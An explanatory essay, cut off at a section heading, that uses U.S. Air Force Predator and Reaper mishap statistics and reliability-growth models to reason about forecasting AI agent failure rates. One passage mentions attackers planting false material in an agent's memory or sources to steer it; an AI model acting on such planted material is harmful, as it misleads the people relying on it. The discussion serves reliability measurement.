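# What military drone mishap records suggest about how AI failure rates change after deployment

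## What counts as a failure for a drone fleet and for an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human supervision. A coding agent, for example, may read a bug report, edit several files, run the tests and submit a fix while its user does something else. Someone who puts a new agent to work can use its failure rate in the first month as a starting figure. To forecast the rate after a year of use, they also have to judge whether it will fall as developers find and fix faults, how fast, and whether it will rise again once people give the agent harder work.

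Public data on AI agents offer little help so far because operators who report failures rarely record how much the agents were used (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*). Military drones have a longer and better-kept record. The U.S. Air Force publishes yearly accident counts and flight hours for two armed drones, the MQ-1 Predator, in service from 1996 to 2018, and the larger MQ-9 Reaper, in service since 2007. The Reaper had flown 1,378,992 hours by fiscal year 2017 (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018, *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates*).

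People flew these drones from the ground, so the record covers people and machines together. It does not measure how safely a machine acts on its own, which limits any comparison with AI agents.

### How a crew flies a Predator or Reaper

A crew on the ground operates a drone, also called a remotely piloted aircraft. The basic Reaper crew is a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a sensor operator, who runs the cameras and guides the weapons. They work in a ground control station, a room or shelter with the screens and controls.

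Two crews in different places usually share an MQ-9 Reaper flight. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet, a launch-and-recovery crew at an airfield near the area of operations handles take-off and landing over a direct radio link, which needs a clear line of sight between the aircraft and a ground antenna. A mission crew in the United States flies the rest over a satellite link. The Air Force calls this remote split operations, and its main advantage is that fewer people have to deploy abroad. This division of labour has started to change. In 2022, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper* entry, Reapers took off and landed automatically over a satellite link, which removes the need for a line-of-sight station at the airfield.

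The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2025) shows how many people can be involved in a single drone flight. On 16 December 2024, a crew launched a Reaper from an undisclosed location in the European region at 13:00 UTC and, shortly after take-off, passed control to a crew at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri. A second pilot took over at about 14:50 to give a colleague with an eight-hour shift a break, and a second sensor operator took over at about 16:00. At 17:00, while the pilot was briefing his relief, the engine's torque reading fell to zero within one second. The crew worked through its checklists for more than twenty minutes as the aircraft sank, then put it down in the Mediterranean. The investigators concluded that a coupling had failed and disconnected the propeller from the engine. The loss came to $13,154,585, and nobody was hurt.

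In that case the hardware failed and the crew could do little, though both people and automatic controls took part in the response. The next published Reaper investigation shows this mixture more clearly. On 31 August 2025 a Reaper flown by a crew in South Dakota lost its engine over the Middle East, 19 hours into a mission. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes an automatic engine restart attempt five seconds after the fault and another almost six minutes later. The crew then tried a manual restart from the checklist and a further one on its own initiative. After all four attempts failed, a liaison officer advised a soft landing to preserve the aircraft, and the crew chose a flat, isolated site. U.S. forces later demolished the wreck there. The investigators blamed a chafed wire in the fuel control unit.

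This was also the drone's first flight with a new engine. White (2026) noted in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* that Air Force rules require a check flight after an engine change on most crewed aircraft but not on the Reaper, though the investigators found no evidence that the engine change had damaged the wire. A failure rate computed from flights like these combines failures of the airframe, software, crews, mechanics and rules.

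### Mishaps and the Class A line

The Air Force Safety Center's *Mishap investigation process* defines a mishap, the military's word for an accident, as any unplanned event that damages Defense Department property, injures department personnel or makes them ill through their work, or harms other people or their property through the department's activities. Because this definition covers even a sprained ankle at work, the Air Force sorts mishaps by severity, from Class A, the worst, down to Class D, with a further category, Class E, for minor events that seem worth recording.

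An aircraft accident is a Class A mishap if it causes a death, a permanent total disability, or at least $2.5 million in direct damage, or if it destroys the aircraft. Class B starts at $600,000 in damage and Class C at $60,000.

The cost threshold for a Class A mishap has changed several times. The Department of Defense raised it from $500,000 to $1 million in 1989 to keep pace with the rising cost of military systems. The department's *Revision to Cost Thresholds for Accident Severity Classification* (2009) raised it to $2 million from 1 October 2009. The Naval Safety Command dates the current figure to 1 October 2019. A higher threshold can lower the mishap count without any change in the flying. In 2009 the department told the services to recalculate their fiscal 2002 baseline rates under the new figures, because it was measuring progress towards a 75 percent reduction from that baseline.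 The other criteria did not change. A destroyed drone is a Class A mishap whatever it cost, so the threshold matters only for drones that come back damaged.

A mishap's class depends on its outcome, regardless of how the crew or equipment behaved. The same engine fault can destroy a drone over open sea but require only a cheap repair beside a runway. Many problems also fall below the threshold for a mishap. Jaussi and Hoffmann describe a 2008 study in which Tvaryanas and Thompson collected all 54 Predator mishaps from fiscal 1997 to 2005 that cost $20,000 or more. They then added 41 near misses from the same fleet and period, for a total of 95 events.

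Severity also affects how much investigators learn from a failure. A Class A investigation usually has several senior officers and direct support from the Safety Center, while a single investigator handles a Class E event. Each investigation ends in recommendations, and the office responsible for a recommendation must carry it out, take some other action, or formally accept the risk. In fiscal 2021 these offices closed 841 recommendations and carried out 79 percent of them as written.

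Losses to enemy action are not mishaps, and the Safety Center leaves them out of its figures. This has made a large difference during the war with Iran. White counted roughly 40 Reapers down since the United States stepped up hostilities in 2025, most of them shot down over Iran or Africa. *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans* (Stassis, 2026) put the Air Force's inventory at around 135 aircraft in mid-May 2026, less than half the fiscal 2022 figure. Some of that fall is probably planned, since the Air Force had meant to retire its oldest Reapers by 2024. *81 US military fighters, helicopters, and drones have been lost or damaged* (Nieberg, 2026) reported a congressional tally that combines operations, strikes and accidents. None of these numbers can substitute for a mishap count. Separating mishaps from enemy action sometimes takes judgment. When a Russian fighter collided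 with a Reaper over the Black Sea during a botched intercept in March 2023, somebody had to decide whether it was an accident or a hostile act.

### Hours flown, annual rates and cumulative rates

A count of mishaps means little without exposure, the amount of use over which the failures occurred. Military aviation measures exposure in flight hours and states rates per 100,000 hours. There are two common versions:

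- The annual rate is the number of mishaps in one year, divided by the hours flown that year, times 100,000.
- The cumulative rate is the number of all mishaps to date, divided by all hours flown to date, times 100,000.

They can differ a good deal, as an invented fleet shows.

| Year | Hours flown | Mishaps | Annual rate | Cumulative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 4 | 20 | 26.7 |
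| 3 | 50,000 | 5 | 10 | 16.3 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 8 | 8 | 9.3 |

By year 4 the fleet's annual rate is 5, but its cumulative rate is still 10 because it includes the crashes of the early years. In year 5 the annual rate rises from 5 to 8, yet the cumulative rate keeps falling. The cumulative rate is an average of the annual rates, weighted by the hours flown in each year, so it falls in any year whose annual rate is below the previous cumulative rate. Someone who looked only at the last column would therefore miss the increase in year 5.

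The annual rate is noisy. If the invented fleet's true rate stayed at 5 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours and mishaps were independent, about 13 percent of years with 100,000 flight hours would still have eight or more mishaps by chance. So one bad year is weak evidence that a fleet has become less safe.

Fleets of different ages are also hard to compare, because cumulative mishap rates generally fall as an aircraft type builds up flight hours. Jaussi and Hoffmann object to comparisons that ignore this difference in what they call platform maturity. Over the five fiscal years to 2005, the Predator fleet's total hours rose from 17,476 to 140,735, while those of the A-10, a crewed attack jet often compared with it, rose from about 3.8 million to about 4.4 million. Jaussi and Hoffmann instead compared the Reaper with crewed aircraft at equal total hours, starting at 100,000 and increasing by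 half at each step.

Flight hours are also an imperfect unit. A 19-hour mission has one take-off and one landing, the same as a one-hour training flight. If much of the danger lies in those two phases, a fleet that moves to longer missions will have fewer mishaps per flight hour even if its take-offs and landings are no safer.

### The same choices for an AI agent

Pan and colleagues describe agents as systems that look things up, run software, keep a memory of earlier steps, plan ahead, and change things in the digital or physical world. A failure rate for such a system is meaningless until someone decides what counts as a failure, how severe it must be to be counted, and what unit of use to divide by. The Air Force settled all three for its drones long ago, but there is no agreed standard for agents.

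Pan and colleagues propose a broader definition of failure than the one used for drone mishaps. They would count a wrong result, but also a breach of policy or privacy, an unauthorised action, or a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning. By contrast, a Reaper crew that skipped a checklist and landed safely would not add to the Class A mishap count. Under their definition, an agent succeeds if it notices that it lacks the information to proceed and stops or asks a person. The broader definition should catch problems earlier, but a failure rate based on it can't be compared directly with a drone mishap rate.

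Developers also have to decide whether to count failures caused by deliberate attacks. An attacker can plant false material in an agent's memory or in the sources it consults to steer what it does later. A developer who left such cases out, much as the Air Force leaves out shootdowns, would report a lower failure rate. Pan and colleagues instead include hostile conditions in the stated setting for which a reliability claim holds. That seems better for an agent that reads the open internet, where such attacks are part of ordinary use.

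Severity matters because, as Pan and colleagues observe, most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. They approximate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. For example, if one agent fails on 10 tasks in every 1,000 at an average cost of $20, its failures cost 20 cents per task. If another fails on 1 task in 1,000 at an average cost of $5,000, its failures cost $5 per task, 25 times as much despite the lower failure rate. A severity cutoff like the Class A line counts only the costly failures, but this leaves few events, so the estimated failure rate takes a long time to stabilize.

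Pan and colleagues mention miles, task-hours and tool calls as units of use. A tool call is a single use of outside software by the agent. The choice of unit can reverse a trend. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks in its first month, with 20 tool calls per task, and fails 20 times. A year later it handles 10,000 longer tasks in a month, with 100 calls each, and fails 40 times. Failures per task have doubled, while failures per 100,000 tool calls have dropped from 10 to 4. Both figures are correct, but a forecast made in one unit will look wrong to someone who checks it in the other.

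A failure rate also applies to a particular version of the system. Pan and colleagues argue that whenever a developer changes the model, the prompt or a tool, someone should retest the affected parts, because the earlier evidence may no longer hold. An agent's developer may change all three within a year of use, and the forecaster then has to decide whether to continue the old count or start a new one.

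## How did drone mishap rates change as the fleets flew more?

The Predator crashed far less often per flight hour as the Air Force flew it more. Its Class A mishap rate fell from 52.8 per 100,000 hours in fiscal 2001 to 3.5 in fiscal 2010 (October 2009 to September 2010). The Reaper's rate started lower and fell faster. The rates below come from the Air Force Safety Center's tables.

| Fiscal years | Predator, Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours | Reaper, Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours |
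|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 52.8 | not in service |
| 2005 | 24.4 | not in service |
| 2006 | 8.7 | not in service |
| 2007–09 | 7.2 | 17.5 |
| 2010–14 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Whole record | 6.4 (to retirement in 2018) | 2.3 (to 2021) |

Over its career the Predator had 134 Class A mishaps in 2,079,054 flight hours, and the Air Force lost 117 aircraft. By the end of fiscal 2021 the Reaper had 62 mishaps in 2,673,310 hours. The Global Hawk, a much larger, high-altitude surveillance drone, had 9 in 311,280 hours, or 2.9 per 100,000 hours.

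The Predator's Class A mishaps rose from 5 in fiscal 2006 to 13 in fiscal 2009 as its yearly flight hours more than tripled, from about 57,000 to about 188,000. Its mishap rate fell over the same period, from 8.7 to 6.9 per 100,000 flight hours. An officer in charge of Predators told Air & Space Forces Magazine that an average F-16 wing flew about 15,000 hours a year in combat with 72 aircraft, and that his Predators flew about ten times as much. He said that when a small fleet flies that many hours, people think the drones are "falling out of the sky".

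The Reaper's yearly mishap counts and flight hours show when its mishap rate improved. Jaussi and Hoffmann took these figures from the Safety Center's website in April 2018.

| Fiscal year | Class A mishaps | Hours flown | Annual rate | Cumulative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 4 | 25,391 | 15.8 | 19.1 |
| 2010 | 1 | 56,103 | 1.8 | 10.1 |
| 2011 | 2 | 86,526 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| 2012 | 4 | 118,039 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
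| 2013 | 3 | 155,802 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| 2014 | 4 | 179,560 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 2015 | 10 | 199,967 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 2016 | 5 | 238,674 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 2017 | 4 | 291,927 | 1.4 | 3.1 |

Nearly all of the fall in the annual rate came between 2009 and 2010. After that, it moved between 1.4 and 5.0 with no clear direction. The cumulative rate fell every year except 2015, as the early mishaps were averaged over more flying.

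Between its 2017 and 2021 totals, the Reaper added 19 mishaps and about 1.29 million hours, a rate of at most 1.5 per 100,000 hours for fiscal 2018–21. Later figures cover all Air Force drones together. *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) lists three Class A mishaps in 2018, six in each of the next three years, four in 2022, nine in 2023, seven in 2024 and three in 2025 up to August. Air Force Times (2024) reported a 2023 rate of 2.91 per 100,000 hours, the highest since fiscal 2016 (3.58) and about two and a half times the rate for crewed aircraft (1.18). A later section discusses why the improvement stalled.

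### What the Reaper inherited from the Predator

The Reaper had a higher mishap rate at first than the older Predator, even though General Atomics built both drones and the Air Force had flown Predators for a decade by 2007. In fiscal 2007–09, the Reaper had 17.5 mishaps per 100,000 hours, compared with 7.2 for the Predator. The Reaper's rate is uncertain because it is based on ten mishaps at most, and the true rate could have been anywhere from about 8 to 33.

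When each fleet reached 100,000 flight hours, the Reaper's cumulative mishap rate was 11.5 and the Predator's was about 27. By fiscal 2010–14, the Reaper's rate had fallen below the Predator's, at 2.3 compared with 4.3.

In 2007, the two obvious reference figures for forecasting the new drone's mishap rate both came from the Predator. The Predator's rate at the time was too low by a factor of about 2.4, and its rate over its first 100,000 hours was too high by about the same factor. A rate between the two seems a reasonable first guess for a new model from the same maker, though one pair of drones is weak evidence for a general rule.

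Introducing a new model also raises the average mishap rate at first. In fiscal 2009, the Reaper flew about 12 percent of the two fleets' hours but had 4 of their 17 mishaps, or about 24 percent.

### The Reaper against crewed aircraft

In 2009 the Department of Defense wrote that drones had historically had mishap rates ten to a hundred times those of crewed military aircraft, but that their rates were now similar to those of crewed aircraft early in their service. To see how similar, Jaussi and Hoffmann chose six crewed aircraft for which the Air Force was a launch customer and which had flown at least 250,000 hours: the F-16, F-15 and F-22 fighters, the A-10 attack jet, the U-2 spy plane and the B-1 bomber. They left out trainers, cargo aircraft and helicopters. They also left out the Predator drone, because it had a piston engine and all six crewed aircraft have turbines.

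They then calculated each aircraft's cumulative Class A mishap rate at up to seven points, from 100,000 to 1,139,063 total flight hours. When a point fell between two year-ends, they interpolated linearly. Some aircraft had not flown enough by 2017 to reach the later points.

| Total hours | Reaper | F-16 | F-15 | A-10 | U-2 | B-1 | F-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 13.3 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
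| 150,000 | 8.5 | 15.3 | 10.6 | 11.2 | 11.1 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 225,000 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 337,500 | 5.2 | 12.3 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 | – |
| 506,250 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 4.3 | – |
| 759,375 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 4.8 | 4.4 | – | – | – |
| 1,139,063 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 | – | – | – |

The comparison used a chi-square goodness-of-fit test to check whether two columns differed by more than chance. The test squares the gap between the two figures at each point, divides it by the lower aircraft's figure, and compares the sum of the results with a cut-off. Only the F-16 differed significantly from the Reaper, with a sum of 43.79 against a cut-off of 12.59. The sums for the F-15 and A-10 were 3.56 and 3.67. The B-1's sum was 9.42, just below its cut-off of 9.49.

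A chi-square test needs counts, and these are rates. We know how much a count varies by chance (a count of 40 typically varies by about six), but we can't work this out from a rate alone. The size of a rate also depends on its unit. Stating the same rates per million hours instead of per 100,000 would make every figure ten times larger, and the chi-square sum too. The F-15's sum would rise from 3.56 to 35.6, which is highly significant, although the flying hadn't changed. When Jaussi and Hoffmann repeated the test with rates per 150,000 hours, the F-16's sum rose to 63.92 even though they had dropped a comparison point.

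The seven points are also not independent, because the cumulative rate at 150,000 hours includes every mishap from before 100,000 hours. The paper acknowledges that this use of the test is unusual and says it is meant to describe the comparisons, not to support statistical conclusions.

The yearly counts in the paper's appendix allow a simpler check. By the end of fiscal 2016, the Reaper had flown 1,087,065 hours and had 39 Class A mishaps. At the same number of hours, the F-15 and the A-10 each had about 43, and the F-16 had about 75. Chance easily explains the gap of four, but the gap of 36 between the Reaper and the F-16 is more than three standard deviations. At 506,250 hours, the Reaper had about 21 mishaps, the B-1 about 22 and the U-2 31, a difference that chance could produce. The paper's main result therefore holds up, even though its own test is too weak to support it.

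The Reaper's cumulative rate of 11.5 mishaps per 100,000 hours at the first point, 100,000 hours, is slightly too high. The Reaper had 10 mishaps by 52,394 hours and 11 by 108,497, so the rate at 100,000 hours must have been 10 or 11. The error comes from interpolating the rate instead of the count.

A fairer objection to the comparison is that the F-16, F-15 and A-10 all passed a million hours in the mid-1980s, and the whole Air Force has become safer since. The F-22 is least affected by this problem, since it reached 100,000 hours in fiscal 2011, a year after the Reaper. At 100,000 hours, the F-22 had 6 or 7 mishaps and the Reaper had 10 or 11. By 225,000 hours, the F-22 had 13 and the Reaper had 14. The missions also differ, and the comparison doesn't account for cost or crew qualifications.

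The crewed aircraft records also show that mishap rates do not always fall as a fleet flies more. The F-16's cumulative rate fell steeply at first but then barely moved between 100,000 and 225,000 hours, because the fleet had 17 mishaps in 1982 alone. The B-1's rate fell to 3.3 by 369,074 hours, then rose to 4.7 by 531,573. The A-7, an older attack jet, had no early decline in Air Force service, and its rate was 8.2 at 48,896 hours and 8.7 at 379,045. Jaussi and Hoffmann attribute this at least partly to the Navy having flown it first. If they are right, some of the early learning happened before the Air Force began counting.

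### Did the Predator match the F-16?

The Air Force's own tables show that the Predator had nearly twice the F-16's Class A mishap rate at a similar number of flight hours, although the Air Force claimed in 2007 that their records matched at the same age. The Predator had about 26 mishaps by 96,000 hours, while the F-16 had 14 by 92,398 hours, according to the Safety Center's table, *F-16 Flight Mishap History*.

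The gap then narrowed, and the Air Force's claim, wrong when it was made, came close to being true a decade later. With the next two years included, the Predator had about 42 mishaps in 198,000 hours, against 31 for the F-16 in 199,787. By the end of its career, the Predator had 134 mishaps in 2,079,054 hours, and the F-16 had about 121 at the same number of hours. The counts of destroyed aircraft were closer still, at 117 Predators and about 112 F-16s.

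The rates also support the officer's statement to the magazine that the Predator was getting safer faster than the F-16 had. Between roughly 100,000 and 2 million flight hours, the Predator's cumulative mishap rate fell from about 27 to 6.4, while the F-16's fell from about 15 to 5.8. A fleet that starts with a worse rate has more room to improve, so the Predator's faster improvement doesn't by itself show better management.

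### Pioneer and Hunter

The drones before the Predator had higher mishap rates. The Pioneer, a small drone that the Navy and Marine Corps flew from the 1980s, had more than 300 mishaps per 100,000 hours by the Pentagon's count in the early 2000s. The Army's Hunter reportedly had 255 per 100,000 hours before 1996 and 16 afterwards, or about one mishap every 390 hours before and one every 6,250 after.

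Three Hunters crashed within a few weeks in 1995, and the Pentagon gave up its plans for full production. By the usual account, the Army and the manufacturer then examined how each part of the aircraft could fail. They traced many of the crashes to the servo actuators, the small motors that move the control surfaces, and improved them. The Hunter's mishap rate seems to have dropped because engineers stopped to look for faults, rather than gradually as the fleet flew more hours. Both fleets were small, so their rates are rough.

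The Predator's mishap rate improved faster than Pentagon planners expected. The Department of Defense's *UAV Roadmap 2002* (2002), written when the department had just over 90 drones in the field, set a target for the larger models of fewer than 20 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours by fiscal 2009 and fewer than 15 by fiscal 2015. The Predator beat both figures in fiscal 2006, with 8.7 mishaps per 100,000 hours.

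### How good are the counts?

The rising dollar threshold for a Class A mishap explains little of the decline in the Predator's mishap rate, which fell from 52.8 to 6.9 before the threshold rose in October 2009. The threshold also matters less for drones than for other aircraft, because about seven of every eight Predator Class A mishaps destroyed the aircraft and so counted as Class A whatever the damage cost.

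In 2023, Air Force drones had 2.91 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours and 0.23 in Class B, the next most serious category. Crewed aircraft had 1.18 in Class A and 1.95 in Class B. Few drone accidents fall near the line between the two classes, so moving that line reclassifies few of them.

The cost threshold for counting a mishap doubled to $2 million on the first day of fiscal 2010, and the Predator's rate halved that year, from 6.9 to 3.5. Applied to 2009, the new threshold might have excluded one or two of the Predator's 13 mishaps, but the 2010 rate implies only seven or eight mishaps that year. Chance could account for much of the remaining drop, so the halving is weak evidence that the Predator suddenly became safer. The Reaper's drop from 15.8 to 1.8 is harder to attribute to the threshold and chance. At its 2009 rate, it would have had about nine mishaps in fiscal 2010, but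 it had one.

The earliest rates are the least certain because they are based on few mishaps. The Predator's rate of 52.8 in fiscal 2001 reflects a handful of mishaps by a fleet that had flown under 20,000 hours in total around that time. If there were four, the true rate could have been from about 14 to 135. The long decline is real, since the later rates are far below even the bottom of that range, but nobody can say precisely how steep it was at first.

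The counts also change after publication. Air Force Times (2018) reported that the Reaper had just had its lowest Class A rate yet, with four mishaps in a record 292,000 hours. The Safety Center later raised that fiscal 2017 count to six, which raises the rate from 1.4 to 2.1. That is higher than the rates first published for 2010 and 2013, so fiscal 2017 is no longer the record low. The Reaper's count for fiscal 2015 also rose, from 10 to 11. For all Air Force drones in fiscal 2011, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day* reported the Safety Center's initial figures of 13 mishaps and a rate of 3.8. Later tables list 15 mishaps, which would make the rate about 4.4.

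All three revisions were upward. Investigations often finish after the fiscal year ends, and repair bills can grow. The most recent years in any table are therefore likely to look somewhat better than they will after revision, and a forecaster who fits a curve to them will tend to overestimate the improvement.

Headline mishap figures can exclude drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF’s Flying Mishap Rate Is Down* reported that the Air Force had 17 Class A mishaps in fiscal 2009 and a rate of 0.80, the lowest in ten years. The Predator and Reaper had 17 between them that year. Crewed aircraft also crashed in 2009, so the total can't have included the drones.

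Combat losses, which these counts exclude, have lately outnumbered accidents. In April 2026, Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force’s Reaper fleet* reported at least 16 Reapers shot down over Iran and 7 by the Houthis in Yemen, compared with 12 lost in accidents since 2021. Predicting how many drones will be left next year requires both numbers, but excluding shootdowns is right for measuring how a fleet's own faults and errors change with use.

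## What curve fits the decline, and would it have forecast later years?

Engineers often see a failure rate fall quickly at first and then more slowly. In 1964 Duane, an engineer at General Electric, plotted failures of five types of system, including hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine, according to a chapter on his model by SaRS, Britain's Safety and Reliability Society. He used logarithmic scales, where equal steps along an axis multiply the value by the same factor. When engineers kept fixing what broke, the cumulative failure rate fell along a straight line as test hours built up.

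Crow, a statistician working for the US Army, turned this line into a statistical model in the 1970s. The model has two parameters: λ, which sets the scale, and β, the growth exponent, which sets how fast the rate changes. If T is the total hours to date:

- Expected failures to date are λT^β.
- The cumulative rate is λT^(β−1).
- The current rate is λβT^(β−1), which is β times the cumulative rate.

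Actual failures vary by chance around the expected number. Each doubling of total hours multiplies both rates by 2^(β−1). They stay constant if β is 1, fall by 29 percent with each doubling if β is 0.5, and rise if β is above 1.

The Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-189C*, a 2011 handbook on reliability growth, lists exponents from military development programmes. For equipment measured by time or distance, they correspond to β between 0.47 and 0.77, averaging 0.66. Duane thought 0.5 would work for everything, which the handbook calls unrealistic.

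### Fitting the Predator and the Reaper

The Safety Center's figures come in yearly totals, so the fit has to use mishaps per year instead of the exact hour of each crash. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the β under which the observed yearly counts are most probable. That β solves

Σ nᵢ (Tᵢ^β ln Tᵢ − Tᵢ₋₁^β ln Tᵢ₋₁) / (Tᵢ^β − Tᵢ₋₁^β) = N ln Tₖ

where nᵢ is the number of mishaps in year i, Tᵢ is total hours at the end of that year, N is all mishaps so far and Tₖ is total hours at the end of the last year. The scale then follows as λ = N / Tₖ^β, which makes the curve pass exactly through the latest total.

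Over the Predator's whole career, β is about 0.54 and λ about 0.052. For the Reaper up to fiscal 2021, β is about 0.56 and λ about 0.016. For both drones, the cumulative rate therefore fell by about a quarter with each doubling of hours. Both exponents are within the handbook's range, towards the faster-improving end.

The Predator curve gives 25 or 26 mishaps by 96,000 hours, and the fleet had about 26. It fits single years less well, giving about 13 mishaps per 100,000 hours in fiscal 2005 and 11 in 2006, when the actual rates were 24.4 and 8.7. The Reaper curve gives four to five mishaps in fiscal 2015, and the fleet had 11. If the curve were right, chance would produce 11 or more mishaps in such a year less than 1 percent of the time.

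*Peacetime Attrition Analysis of Selected Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Yu, 2008), a Canadian defence research study, reprints yearly Pentagon figures for two older drones, the Pioneer and the Hunter. The same method gives β of about 0.45 for the Pioneer and 0.37 for the Hunter, which would mean faster improvement than the Predator's. But the Pioneer's exponent depends heavily on nine accidents in its first 96 hours. The Hunter had nine accidents in its first 3,526 hours and three in the next 16,537. Its accident rate dropped suddenly around the time engineers reworked it, so a single exponent describes neither period.

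### Would an early fit have forecast the rest?

A curve fitted to the whole record uses information that nobody had at the start. A back-test is more demanding because it fits the curve only to data up to some early year, then compares the forecast with what happened. Once β is known, the expected cumulative number of mishaps at a later total T_later is N × (T_later / T_now)^β, where N is the number of mishaps at T_now.

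By the end of fiscal 2005, the Predator had about 37 mishaps in 140,735 hours, and the fitted exponent β was about 0.655. By the end of its career, the fleet had flown 14.8 times as many hours. Raising 14.8 to the power 0.655 gives 5.8, so the forecast was about 215 career mishaps, but the Predator had 134. For the Reaper, data up to fiscal 2012 give a β of about 0.52 and a forecast of 52 mishaps by fiscal 2021, but it had 62.

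The table adds earlier and later starting points. The exponent's standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is roughly β/√N. The ranges in brackets run one standard error either side, so they should contain the true value about two times in three. They are somewhat too narrow because they ignore chance variation in the mishap counts. The next two columns replace the fitted β with Duane's 0.5 and the handbook's average of 0.66.

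| Fleet, data up to | Mishaps so far | Fitted β | Forecast from the fit | Forecast with β = 0.5 | Forecast with β = 0.66 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator, mid-2002 | 17 | 0.93 | 510 (220–1,160) | 106 | 190 | 134 |
| Predator, fiscal 2005 | 37 | 0.655 | 215 (160–290) | 142 | 219 | 134 |
| Reaper, fiscal 2009 | 10 | 0.90 | 340 (110–1,030) | 71 | 134 | 62 |
| Reaper, fiscal 2010 | 11 | 0.58 | 71 (41–126) | 55 | 91 | 62 |
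| Reaper, fiscal 2012 | 17 | 0.52 | 52 (40–68) | 50 | 70 | 62 |
| Reaper, fiscal 2014 | 24 | 0.51 | 49 (43–57) | 49 | 61 | 62 |

The first row is rougher than the others because it uses the Pentagon figures that Yu reprints, which put the Predator at 33,416 hours by 2000, nearly twice the Safety Center's total at about that time. The forecasts also use the hours the fleets later flew, which someone forecasting in 2005 would have had to guess.

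A curve fitted to early data can forecast badly. In 2009 the Reaper's failure rate looked almost constant, and the fitted curve forecast 340 mishaps, more than five times as many as happened. Adding a single good year, with one mishap in 56,103 hours, cut the forecast to 71.

This happens because an error in the exponent, β, has a larger effect the further the curve is extrapolated. With ten mishaps, the standard error of β was about 0.28. The Reaper's hours grew 51-fold between 2009 and 2021, and 51 to the power 0.28 is about 3, so an error of that size could triple the forecast or cut it to a third. With β around 0.6, it takes nearly 40 failures before one standard error adds no more than 25 percent to a forecast for ten times the hours.

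The Reaper fits also depend on how the earliest mishaps are treated. Six mishaps came in the 27,003 hours before fiscal 2009, and the fits in the table assume they were spread evenly over those hours. Treating that period as a single group instead lowers the fiscal 2012 exponent from 0.52 to 0.41 and the forecast from 52 to 41.

The borrowed exponents did better than the fitted ones when data were scarce. Duane's 0.5 came within 22 percent of the actual total in all six rows, although choosing it benefits from hindsight, since the two fleets ended at 0.54 and 0.56. The handbook's 0.66 would have been a more natural choice at the time. It overshot by 42 percent in the first row and by 116 percent in the third, still much less than the fits did. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), an expert panel's review of Pentagon practice, similarly recommends planning tests with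 a β taken from already tested systems of similar structure.

The same panel, however, did not support using these models to predict future reliability without thorough validation, and it expected validation to show that they fail beyond the very near future. Six forecasts for two related drones are a small validation, and their results are mixed. The 2012 Reaper forecast was only 16 percent too low after nine years and an eightfold increase in hours. The 2005 Predator forecast was 60 percent too high, although the actual figure, 134, is within two standard errors of it.

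For both fleets, even the poor forecasts, which assumed a continued decline, were more accurate than assuming no further decline. If the Predator had kept its fiscal 2005 rate, it would have had about 510 mishaps over its career. If the Reaper had kept its average rate up to 2012, it would have had 145 mishaps by fiscal 2021.

### A fall to a floor

If β is below 1, the failure rate on a power-law curve keeps falling toward zero for as long as the system operates, which can't be literally true of a machine with one engine and a human crew. The curve also implies an infinite failure rate at the start of operation.

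A rival model tracks each failure mode, or way a system can fail, separately. Engineers fix some failure modes once they see them and leave others alone, usually because a fix costs too much or isn't feasible. The National Research Council describes the resulting curve as a staircase, in which the failure rate stays level while the design is unchanged and drops when engineers make a fix. The largest drops tend to come early, because the most frequent failure modes show up first and fixing them lowers the rate most.

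In this model, the failure rate has a floor. Suppose engineers will fix the modes responsible for a share s of the initial failure rate, and each fix removes a fraction d of its mode's failures. The rate can't fall below (1 − sd) of its initial value, because the unfixed modes leave (1 − s) and the imperfect fixes leave s(1 − d). The Department of Defense handbook reports that d averaged 0.70 in past programmes and ranged from 0.55 to 0.85, and it warns against planning on s above 0.96. With s at 0.95 and d at 0.70, the floor is about a third of the initial rate. With the highest of these values, 0.96 and 0.85, it is a little under a fifth.

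The Predator improved more than that. Its mishap rate fell about sixfold between its first 96,000 hours and fiscal 2010–14, so one round of fixes to the original design is unlikely to explain the drop, even with unusually good engineering. The Air Force also changed how it flew the drone, who flew it and what missions it flew. Such things change less in development testing, where the handbook's figures come from.

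The Reaper's mishap rate fell after eight years in which it seemed to have reached its floor. From fiscal 2010 to 2017 the rate averaged 2.7, with no clear trend. If it had stayed at 2.7, the fleet would have had about 35 mishaps over the next four years, but it had at most 19. Until a rate starts falling again, it is hard to tell whether it has reached its floor or only paused.

Forecasts that assume the rate has reached a floor are also uncertain because they rest on few mishaps. In 2012 the natural estimate of the rate was the average since 2010, which was based on seven mishaps. That average would have forecast 80 mishaps by fiscal 2021, compared with the 62 that happened. But the true rate could easily have been less than half or more than double the estimate, which gives a forecast range of about 42 to nearly 150.

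### A bound for software whose faults are fixed once found

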